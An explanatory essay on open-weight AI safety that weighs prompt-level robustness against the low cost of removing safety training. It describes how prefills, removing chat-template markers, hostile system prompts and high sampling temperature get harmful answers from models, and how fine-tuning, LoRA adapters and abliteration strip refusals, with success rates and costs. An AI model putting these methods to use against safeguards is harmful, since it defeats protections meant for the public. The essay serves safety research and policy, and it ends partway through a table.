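# Does it matter whether open-weight AI models resist prompt-level attacks when their safety training can be cheaply removed?

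## What users of an open-weight model control, and what the dispute is about

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers keep the training data and training code private.

Developers train open-weight models, much as they train ChatGPT or Claude, to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Someone who has downloaded the weights can defeat that training by changing either the text that goes into the model or the weights themselves. Changing the weights has become quick and cheap, so people now dispute whether it is still worth making a model resist attacks through its input text.

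Open-weight models are now capable and widely used. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of them. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall (2026) in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

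### How a model produces a reply

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection, and the largest open-weight models have more than a trillion of them. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers when the model's output is wrong. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares the weights to the knobs and dials on a machine.

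The finished network takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability as P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the user's request and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens of the reply so far. Each new token therefore depends on the request and on whatever is already in the reply, regardless of who put it there.

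Developers build this behaviour in stages. Pre-training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which can plausibly continue any passage. Further training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Part of this later stage, called safety training, teaches it to refuse harmful requests. According to Struppek and colleagues, safety training often works by making refusal tokens highly likely immediately after a harmful request.

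Safety training of this kind changes what the model tends to write, but may leave what it has learned largely intact. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes between whether a model contains dangerous knowledge and whether it will provide that knowledge to a user. Anyone who downloads the model gets both the refusals and everything else it has learned, stored in the same file of numbers.

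### One conversation as the model receives it

Hugging Face, a leading website for sharing open models, gives a harmless example in *Chat templates*, part of its documentation. The conversation begins with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before everything else) for a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate. The user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting.

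The software stores these as two messages, each labelled with its author. The model takes in only a single run of tokens, so a chat template joins the messages, using a fixed pattern of markers to distinguish the system's text, the user's text and the model's own. Here it places one marker before the pirate instruction, another before the question, an end marker after each, and a final marker that opens the model's turn. The model continues from that point, answering in pirate dialect that helicopters are flying machines and that the correct number is zero.

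A person running the model on their own computer can change every part of that sequence. They can easily rewrite or delete the system prompt, and they can also edit the template, to which models are sensitive. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If the marker that opens the model's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's question instead of answering it. Developers normally use the template's format in safety training too, so changing the template can take the model outside the conditions in which it learned to refuse.

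The user can also write the beginning of the reply, which the model then treats as its own words. This is called prefill, and it has ordinary uses. For example, someone who wants an answer in JSON can supply the opening bracket and the first field name, and the model will continue in that format. In the pirate conversation, a user could start the reply by stating that three helicopters is the usual limit. The model would then continue from that statement, with nothing in the sequence to show that the user wrote it.

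If a user begins the model's answer to a harmful request with compliant text, the model is less likely to go on to refuse. That is why prefilling let Struppek and colleagues get harmful answers from every open-weight model they tested. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user can prefill that too.

Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a low "temperature" it nearly always picks the most likely token, while at a higher one it picks less likely tokens more often. A refusal is only a very likely continuation, so raising the temperature increases the chance of a different response.

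Prompt-level configuration is everything a user can set without changing the weights: the chat template, system prompt, prefill and sampling settings. Prompt-level attacks use these settings or a cleverly worded request (a "jailbreak"), and they also leave the weights unchanged. Prompt-level robustness is how well a model keeps refusing under such attacks.

Weight-level removal changes a model's weights so that the model stops refusing. One method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a small set of examples. The other is refusal-direction ablation, also called abliteration, which edits the weights to disable a direction in the model's internal activity that largely controls refusal. The altered model then answers a plainly worded harmful request under its normal template. It is also an ordinary file that whoever altered it can publish. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point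 out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person's modification can therefore reach many others, who only have to download it.

### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The provider can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also change the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of GPT-4o. OpenAI updated it in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not roll back the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and that model had more than three million downloads a month. Developers sometimes publish filters alongside open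 weights, but a user running the model on their own machine can leave them off.

| Part of the system | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider writes it in its own apps; customers of the programming interface usually write their own | User writes it |
| Chat template | Provider applies it | User can edit or skip it |
| Start of the reply | User can write it only if the provider allows | User can write it |
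| Sampling settings | User can change what the provider exposes | User sets them |
| Input and output filters | Provider runs them | User can switch them off |
| Weights | Provider keeps them; some providers sell fine-tuning | User can alter them |

Prefill illustrates the difference. Anthropic supports it on some of its models and returns an error on the others. Users cannot override this restriction.

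The division in the table is less sharp in practice. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used providers' fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models. A large group of users also falls in between, because they use an open-weight model through a company that runs it for them, as OpenRouter's customers do. They usually cannot change the weights of the copy they use, but they can write the system prompt, and Struppek and colleagues report that several providers' interfaces accept prefills. These users can therefore carry out some prompt-level attacks without any hardware of their own.

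### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is usually another AI model but sometimes a person. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how the judge scores answers and how many attempts the attacker gets.

Responses are hard to score because many are neither clean refusals nor clean compliance. In a pilot test, *Guardrails Under Test* graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 open and closed models. Full refusals made up 57 percent. Another 15 percent were "hedged compliance", where the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. A judge that looked only at the opening would have counted 72 percent of responses as refusals.

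Struppek and colleagues used two judge models. One scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how much it would help someone do harm, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. The other labelled each answer harmful or not. Their main figures count an attack only when both judges agreed, which lowers the measured success rate. They also counted harmful instructions in a model's written reasoning even if its final answer was a refusal, which raises the rate. Neither judge could establish whether the instructions would work. Such judges are also not perfectly consistent, and Cisco's researchers, who tested eight open-weight models for *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), caution that repeating their runs might not give identical results.

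The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 2 percent of the time, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2 percent for one attempt, about 10 percent for five and about 90 percent for 115. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once tends to refuse it again, but the effect is still large. Struppek and colleagues sent each of 179 harmful requests 115 times with no prefill or other trick, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of them. *Guardrails Under Test* describes its pilot figures as a lower bound because the pilot allowed only one attempt. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

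For a determined user of a downloaded model, the many-attempts figure is probably more realistic, because nobody is watching and another attempt uses only a little electricity. The single-attempt figure better describes a casual user who asks once and gives up.

### Cost, skill and reach

Cost here means the money, computing power and time that a method takes on top of running the model, which can itself be expensive. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise just to serve. Someone who edits the prompt needs these as much as someone who edits the weights. Some costs recur with every request, while others fall only once, on whoever does the work first.

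Skill means what a person has to know in order to carry the method out. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers:

- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and other off-the-shelf tools
- skilled developers, with a single computing node and public tools for fine-tuning and model editing
- professional teams, able to fine-tune a whole model and engineer the system around it
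- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing power are comparable to a developer's own

Reach is the number of people who have access to a method and would complete its steps. Low cost and low skill requirements increase reach, but a person may still never have heard of the method, or may lose interest at the second step. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect many users of open-weight models to lack "the skill or incentive" to remove safeguards. Reach can also be independent of skill, because people in the lowest skill tier can download a model that someone in a higher tier has already modified.

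### The two positions

One position holds that prompt-level robustness in an open-weight model is pointless. Even if the model refuses under a strange template or a hostile prefill, an attacker can change the weights instead. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the AI security group FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and was able to tamper with all of them, as University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports. Training methods designed to resist such tampering do not yet help much. UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that current ones can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples. Most people do not even need to remove the safeguards themselves, since NPR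 counted more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026. On this view, instead of spending money on hardening the model against prompts, a developer would do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data or to withhold the weights.

The other position is that prompt-level robustness is worth having because far more people can use prompt-level methods. These methods need no training run and no computing power beyond what the model already uses, and some need only a text box. Many people who would try a reworded request or a copied prefill would never fine-tune a model or look for a modified one. Supporters can point to the UK AI Security Institute, which says that filters published alongside open weights can still protect against harmful use by unsophisticated actors, even though users can trivially disable them. Bengio and colleagues reason similarly that when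 hosting sites take models down, this does not stop a motivated person but is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. On this view, a safeguard is useful even if it does not stop the most capable attacker, as long as it stops some people who would otherwise have got a harmful answer and would not have gone on to another method.

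## Changing the prompt, the template or the start of the reply

An attacker can use any prompt-level setting to make the model less likely to begin a refusal or return to one. These methods vary a lot in how well they work and how much knowledge they require.

### Why a forced opening works

Normally a model draws each token of its reply from P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the request and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the reply tokens it has already generated. With a prefill, the user fixes the first k tokens, which Struppek and colleagues write as ŷ₁ … ŷₖ. The model starts at token k + 1, which it draws from P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ). The weights and the request are unchanged, but the model is now continuing a reply that opens with agreement to help.

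This makes a large difference because the probability of a complete harmful answer h is a product. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, split it into the chance of the first token and the chance of everything after it:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Safety training can make a complete harmful answer very unlikely just by making the model unlikely to begin it. Suppose a model begins a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts but, once it has begun, finishes it nine times in ten. Someone who simply asks will get the full answer about once in 11,000 attempts, while someone who writes the opening of the model's reply will get it nine times in ten.

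Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. They tested it by comparing the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the published base models, which had no safety training. Llama 2's chat model began 96 percent of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. Forcing the base models to begin with phrases of this kind prevented most of their harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent for Gemma.

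They also gave the base and chat models the same harmful answers and measured how far the two models' predictions diverged at each token. The gap was wide over the first few tokens and much narrower after that. Prefilling exploits this by supplying the first tokens of the reply. Starting the Llama chat model's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42 percent, and 40 tokens raised it to 57 percent.

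Ordinary training methods tend to produce this result. People who write example replies for a model to imitate are unlikely to write ones that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, trainers score the model's own replies, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening to penalise.

Qi and colleagues therefore trained the Llama chat model further on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The success rate of attacks with a five-token prefill fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent, and with a 40-token prefill from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. The model lost little usefulness, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. This is good evidence that shallow training caused the weakness in that model and that developers can reduce it.

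It is less certain whether the account still fits current models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of today's models as shallow, but cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues for the claim. Results from newer models suggest that some developers have extended safety training beyond the first few tokens of a reply, but not far enough to stop a well-chosen prefill.

### Removing the template's markers

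*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that a model has to follow its chat template but users don't. If a user leaves out the template's markers, a harmful request looks more like ordinary text, and the model may continue it, as a base model would.

Jiang and colleagues sent 520 harmful instructions to eight models, four of them open-weight, and used a judge model to score the replies. When they removed every marker, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 50 percent for Llama 3 8B, from 23 to 56 percent for Mistral 7B and from 0 to 13 percent for Llama 2 7B. They also used a cruder method that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. For a fourth model, Vicuna, this method gave a success rate of 91 percent, compared with 40 percent using the judge model. The judge model's figures are more believable, since a reply can lack a refusal phrase and still contain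 nothing harmful.

Whether something marks the start of the model's turn seems to matter more than whether the format is familiar. An unfamiliar format alone does not explain the effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced a model's markers with another developer's, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to at most 1.5 percent of requests, and Mistral refused more often than it did under its own template. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly at the markers that open its turn than at the words of the reply. Deleting those markers removes the place where this signal is strongest, which may explain the effect.

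*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements. It is mainly about training small models on the output of larger ones, but it also includes tests of three small models as their developers released them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that each model answered.

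| Model | Full template | No start or end markers | No role markers | No markers at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 16 | 22 | 36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18 | 32 | 49 | 32 |

Llama became steadily less safe as it lost markers. Qwen was least safe when only the user and assistant labels were missing, and Gemma barely changed. An attacker would not know in advance which change to make to a new model's prompt format, but could try them all quickly.

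### Rewriting the system prompt

The system prompt is part of x, the text that every token of the reply depends on. Developers train models to follow it, so a user who controls it can influence what the model does. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that changing the system prompt alone could substantially raise or lower the share of requests a model refused.

Some developers and app makers use the system prompt as a safeguard. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a system prompt written to encourage careful refusals. Without any training, it cut compliance from 25.4 to 19.0 percent, averaged over many rewordings of a set of harmful requests. A user who downloads the model can remove that protection by deleting the prompt.

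A model that refuses more often may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception and memory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

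- discriminability, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is higher when refusals track harm more closely
- the response criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is lower when the model refuses more readily

Researchers ran 13 models under eight families of system prompt, each written at three levels of detail. The average criterion was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under those that stressed answering. It shifted in the same direction in every model. Discriminability changed much less, and not consistently. For a model with a discriminability of 2.37, which is about average, raising the criterion from 0.30 to 0.55 reduces refusals from about 81 to 74 percent of unsafe requests and from about 7 to 4 percent of safe ones.

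The effect is modest, but these prompts were not attacks. Even the answering prompts told the model to help only when it was safe, so the experiment doesn't show how much a hostile system prompt could do. The automated labels are also rough. A human rater agreed with them on 69 percent of the 105 replies checked.

### Raising the randomness

The model gives every candidate for the next token a score, s, and the software picks one with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two candidates for the first word, and at T = 1 the refusing one has a probability of 99 percent and the complying one has 1 percent. At T = 2 the complying word's probability rises to about 9 percent. If the software picks it, a shallowly trained model is in the same position as if a user had prefilled that word.

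Other settings limit which tokens the software may pick. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, the complying word in this example could never appear. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens however unlikely they are, so the word would stay available. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025), a search for harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B succeeded more than 90 percent of the time under every top-k setting tried, and notably less often under top-p.

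Huang and colleagues first showed in 2023 that varying settings such as temperature could defeat safety training. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama 2's 7B chat model, the model gave harmful answers to 55 percent of one set of requests and 84 percent of another. The attack draws many samples under many settings, so these figures do not apply to a user who raises the temperature and asks once.

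Newer models hold up better in a single attempt. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took requests that seven recent models refused when the software always chose the most likely token, and sampled them again at a temperature of 2. On average, the models refused 92 percent of these requests again. But over ten samples per request, 15 to 38 percent of the requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. Some of those requests were harmless and had been wrongly refused, so the share of harmful answers must be lower.

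Models that reason before answering have the same weakness. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two such models after making them safer with its own method. They still gave harmful answers more often as sampling became more random, and temperature had the largest effect. On the harder of two benchmarks, the rate of harmful answers rose sharply once the temperature passed 0.8, which is well within the range people use for everyday tasks.

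### Fifty models and 115 openings

The largest study of prefilling, published by Struppek and colleagues in February 2026, tested 50 open-weight models from six developers on 179 plainly harmful requests, most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers devised or collected 23 prefill strategies and prepared five variants of each, giving 115 reply openings per request.

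The researchers report two success rates for each model. The "best single strategy" rate is the percentage of requests for which at least one of a strategy's five variants worked, using the strategy that did best against that model. The "any strategy" rate is the percentage for which at least one of the 115 openings worked. For comparison, the researchers also sorted their 115 attempts without a prefill into groups of five. The table shows these percentages for some of the models, counting only answers that both judges scored as harmful.

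| Model | No prefill, 5 tries | No prefill, 115 tries | Best strategy, 5 openings | Any strategy, 115 openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67 | 93 | 93 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 update) | 54 | 83 | 96 | 99 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16 | 16 | 74 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8 | 9 | 92 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6 | 7 | 87 | 97 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1 | 1 | 32 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning prefilled | 1 | 1 | 17 | 25 |
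| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 15 | 30 | 91 | 100 |

For Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, asking repeatedly works nearly as well as prefilling. Prefilling makes the most difference for models that otherwise refuse reliably, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, where the success rate rose from 9 percent to 100 percent. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. The pattern was much the same on a second set of 313 requests, which also covered topics such as fraud and hate speech.

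Two reasoning models resisted better. The most effective strategy worked on only 32 percent of requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking, and on 17 percent of requests to gpt-oss-120b when the prefill came at the start of its written reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested 32 open models against 56 jailbreak techniques, ranked Qwen3-Next Thinking and the two gpt-oss models as the three safest and attributed this to their reasoning. A model that writes several paragraphs before answering has many chances to refuse after starting to comply.

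The measured strength of this resistance depends on the scoring, though. The 32 percent for Qwen3-Next Thinking counts only answers that both judges rated harmful. One judge alone put the best strategy at 88 percent, and the other at 97 percent. Scoring was difficult partly because reasoning models often wrote out harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Such a model recovers from the prefill too late, because the user of a downloaded model can read everything it writes.

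The user can also remove the model's reasoning. The template for gpt-oss has separate sections for reasoning and for the final answer, and Struppek and colleagues left the reasoning section empty. Without a prefill, this raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer in 115 tries from 1 to 30 percent. With prefills, the share reached 100 percent. A prefill written specifically for gpt-oss succeeded on 92 percent of requests without skipping the reasoning. The researchers imitated how the model usually begins assessing a borderline request, but ended the assessment in favour of answering. A similar prefill for Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 55 percent of requests, or 84 percent when they also cut the reasoning short.

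An attack is less useful if it makes the model less capable, so the researchers also measured performance on MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). When its reasoning was skipped, gpt-oss-120b usually lost between 10 and 54 percentage points on MATH-500, from a baseline of 96 percent. The three prefill strategies that worked best across all models lowered its score by 17, 38 and 34 points. On GPQA Diamond, the average loss was about 15 points, from a baseline of 70 percent. The prefill tailored to gpt-oss lowered scores by only about 5 points on MATH-500 and 4 on GPQA Diamond. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little under most strategies.

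These losses may matter less for misuse than they appear to, because most of the 179 requests are for information that a model can recall with little reasoning. The losses would matter more for someone who needs help adapting a procedure or finding out why it failed. Struppek and colleagues did not test highly technical requests of that kind.

### How much computing power and skill a prefill takes

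The claim that prompt-level attacks need no computing power or skill is nearly true of a single prefill. It is a sentence or two of text and, as Struppek and colleagues note, takes very little code. But the high success rates they report did not come from the sort of sentence most people would try first.

A generic opening that agrees to help succeeded on 19.6 percent of requests on average across the six main models, even with five variants to choose from. Naming the topic of the request raised this to 47.1 percent. The best strategy, imitating an official instruction to the model, averaged 73.7 percent. The next two, inventing a scholarly source and starting a set of instructions, averaged about 67 percent. Strategies that scrambled the text generally did badly. The weak result for generic openings counts against the simplest version of the shallow alignment account, in which a few agreeable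 words should be enough to make a model comply.

The researchers identified the best strategy for each model after running all of them, so a user would not know beforehand which one to choose. The figures for any strategy apply to someone willing to try 115 openings and read the replies.

The openings for 20 of the 23 strategies also came from a modified model. Struppek and colleagues used an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 27B to write them, so that refusals would not interfere. For the other three, short programs altered text that this model had written. The attack in this form therefore depended on a model whose safeguards someone had already removed. Anyone who can run such a model could give it the harmful request directly, and would have a reason to prefill another model only if that one were more capable.

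Still, the modified model was mainly a convenience for writing the more than 20,000 openings the study needed. A person who wants one answer can write one opening by hand. Once somebody has published a strategy that works, others need only copy it and change the topic. The study did not test any openings that people had written unaided, so we don't know how often ordinary users would succeed.

Results from simpler openings vary widely. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, tried 14 fairly basic variants in *Sockpuppeting* (2026), making 420 attempts on each model. Among the models that accepted prefills, success ranged from 0.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack succeeded in 3.3 percent of attempts on the open-weight Qwen3-32B, whereas Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers from a model of the same name on 98 percent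 of requests by using all 115 openings. Much of the gap must come from the counting, since Do counted single attempts and Struppek and colleagues counted the best of many. Some of Do's tests were also attempts to extract a system prompt, not dangerous information. Do also cites earlier work by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis in which stock openings worked 77 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and about 95 percent on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A crude prefill can therefore be enough against some small models, while attacking stronger models takes some knowledge, patience or a good example to copy.

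### Which services accept a prefill

Hosted services differ in whether they allow prefills. Do compared the main ones in April 2026:

| Service | Does it accept prefills? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | On earlier models, but not on Claude 4.6 |
| OpenAI | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | No, in tests with DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Google Vertex AI | Yes for Gemini, no for Claude 4.6 Opus |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, in tests with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini |
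| Common software for running a model on one's own server | Yes, by default |

Trend Micro sells a tool that tests for this attack. Services can also change their rules at any time, so the table shows only what they were at one point. The reason for blocking is clear, though. An OpenAI engineer wrote on the company's forum that it would not offer prefilling because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

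To block prefilling, the service rejects any request whose last message is from the assistant, so the prefill never reaches the model. This is why DeepSeek-R1 gave no harmful answers in 420 attempts through Amazon Bedrock. When Struppek and colleagues ran a version of DeepSeek-R1 on their own hardware, where nothing checked the order of the messages, prefilling got harmful answers to 99 percent of their requests.

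## Training the refusals away

Developers routinely fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes, such as answering customers in a company's style. Removing refusals takes the same software and mathematics.

### What the training minimises

The person doing the fine-tuning supplies example requests, each paired with the reply they want. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe the aim as finding the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

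Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the system prompt, the user's request and the desired reply in example i. The loss, −log p, is zero when the model is certain to give the desired reply and grows as that reply becomes less likely. The software calculates how each weight affects the total loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The formula is the same whether the desired reply is a refusal or a set of harmful instructions.

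The loss for a whole reply is the sum of the losses for its tokens, which helps explain why a few examples are enough. In the earlier example, a model begins a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts but then finishes it nine times in ten. With natural logarithms, the opening contributes about 9.2 to the loss and everything after it about 0.1. Training on that answer therefore mostly makes the model more likely to begin it, and the model can already produce the rest.

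Qi, who also led the later work on shallow safety alignment, and colleagues tested this on Llama 2's 7B chat model and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples and then sent it 330 other harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of replies that a judge model gave its highest harmfulness score.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
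|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

Fine-tuning on ten examples updated Llama's weights only five times. The test requests came from 11 categories of misuse, so ten examples could not have included one from each, and the models must have generalised. In another experiment, ten examples that contained nothing harmful raised the rate to as much as 87 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72 percent for Llama. Those examples made the models more obedient but could not have taught them anything dangerous, so the dangerous content was already there. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, likewise conclude that attackers often use fine-tuning to remove refusals, not to give a model new harmful abilities.

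### Low-rank adapters

Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, because the training software stores extra numbers for each weight. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) cites more than 780 gigabytes for a 65-billion-parameter model. That would fill about ten 80-gigabyte GPUs, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, giving h = Wx. As Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, explain, LoRA leaves W alone and adds a second term:

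h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is a small number called the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W but is built from far fewer numbers. For example, an 8,000 by 8,000 W has 64 million weights. At a rank of 10, A and B together have 160,000, or 0.25% as many. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

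Because W never changes, the software can also store it less precisely. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 to 80 gigabytes at eight bits per weight and at least 35 gigabytes at four bits. A single data-centre GPU can hold that.

The saving barely reduces the attack's effectiveness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the test of 21 open-weight models that the University of Waterloo announced, scored harmful replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Models averaged 0.81 after harmful fine-tuning with LoRA and 0.82 when the fine-tuning changed all their weights. The add-on matrices, known as an adapter, also make a small file. Volkov's adapters were under 100 megabytes, and anyone with a copy of the same model could attach one.

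### How the cost fell

Volkov estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Some early attacks were already cheap. In 2023, Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples. But OpenAI supplied the hardware and kept the resulting weights, so that price is a poor guide to the cost of altering a large model oneself.

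Later the same year, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating training examples. The original model refused 95 percent of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 0.6 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 62 to 63 percent after the change, so it had not become less capable.

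They also compared fine-tuning with a simple prompt-level attack. The original Llama 2 models still refused 35 to 55 percent of another set of 520 requests under that attack. The altered 7B and 70B models refused none. A better prompt would have narrowed the gap, but the comparison shows that a user who changes the weights no longer has to search for a prompt that works.

By July 2024, Volkov could do the same to Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model in five minutes for under $0.50, and to the 70-billion-parameter model in 45 minutes for under $2.50, using standard methods on one GPU. Faster methods cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. On a free cloud service, the smaller model took half an hour. These times exclude preparing the training examples, which Volkov's group had done for earlier studies. The harmfulness scores measured only whether the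 model tried to answer, and Volkov had judged the quality of the answers only by eye.

Later studies of small models found that harmful fine-tuning took similarly little compute. In *Token Buncher* (2025), it took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours, whereas turning a base model into an assistant with no safety training would have taken 500 to 2,560. An attacker therefore needs much less compute when starting from a model that a developer has already trained to be safe and useful. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), safety training took about ten hours on eight GPUs, and the harmful fine-tuning that followed took about three minutes.

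Larger models have not proved harder to alter. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two of them with LoRA on 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B then scored 0.86 for harmfulness and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their respective 8-billion-parameter versions. The larger models refused no more reliably after the attack, and may have given better answers.

### An estimate for a small and a very large model

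The rental cost of a training run is the number of GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour. Few people have published costs for the largest current models, but we can estimate them roughly from Volkov's training times. The 70-billion-parameter model took nine times as long to train as the 8-billion-parameter one, so training time grew roughly in proportion to size.

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026). At four bits each, its weights alone take up 1,400 gigabytes. Eighteen 80-gigabyte GPUs could just hold them, and 24 would leave some room for the training itself. Scaling up from Volkov's 70B run gives an estimate of about 30 GPU-hours, or an hour and a quarter on 24 GPUs. *SERA* (2026) reports a cost of $2,000 for 40 GPU-days, or about $2.08 per GPU-hour.

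| | Llama 3 8B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at four bits each | 4 GB | 1,400 GB |
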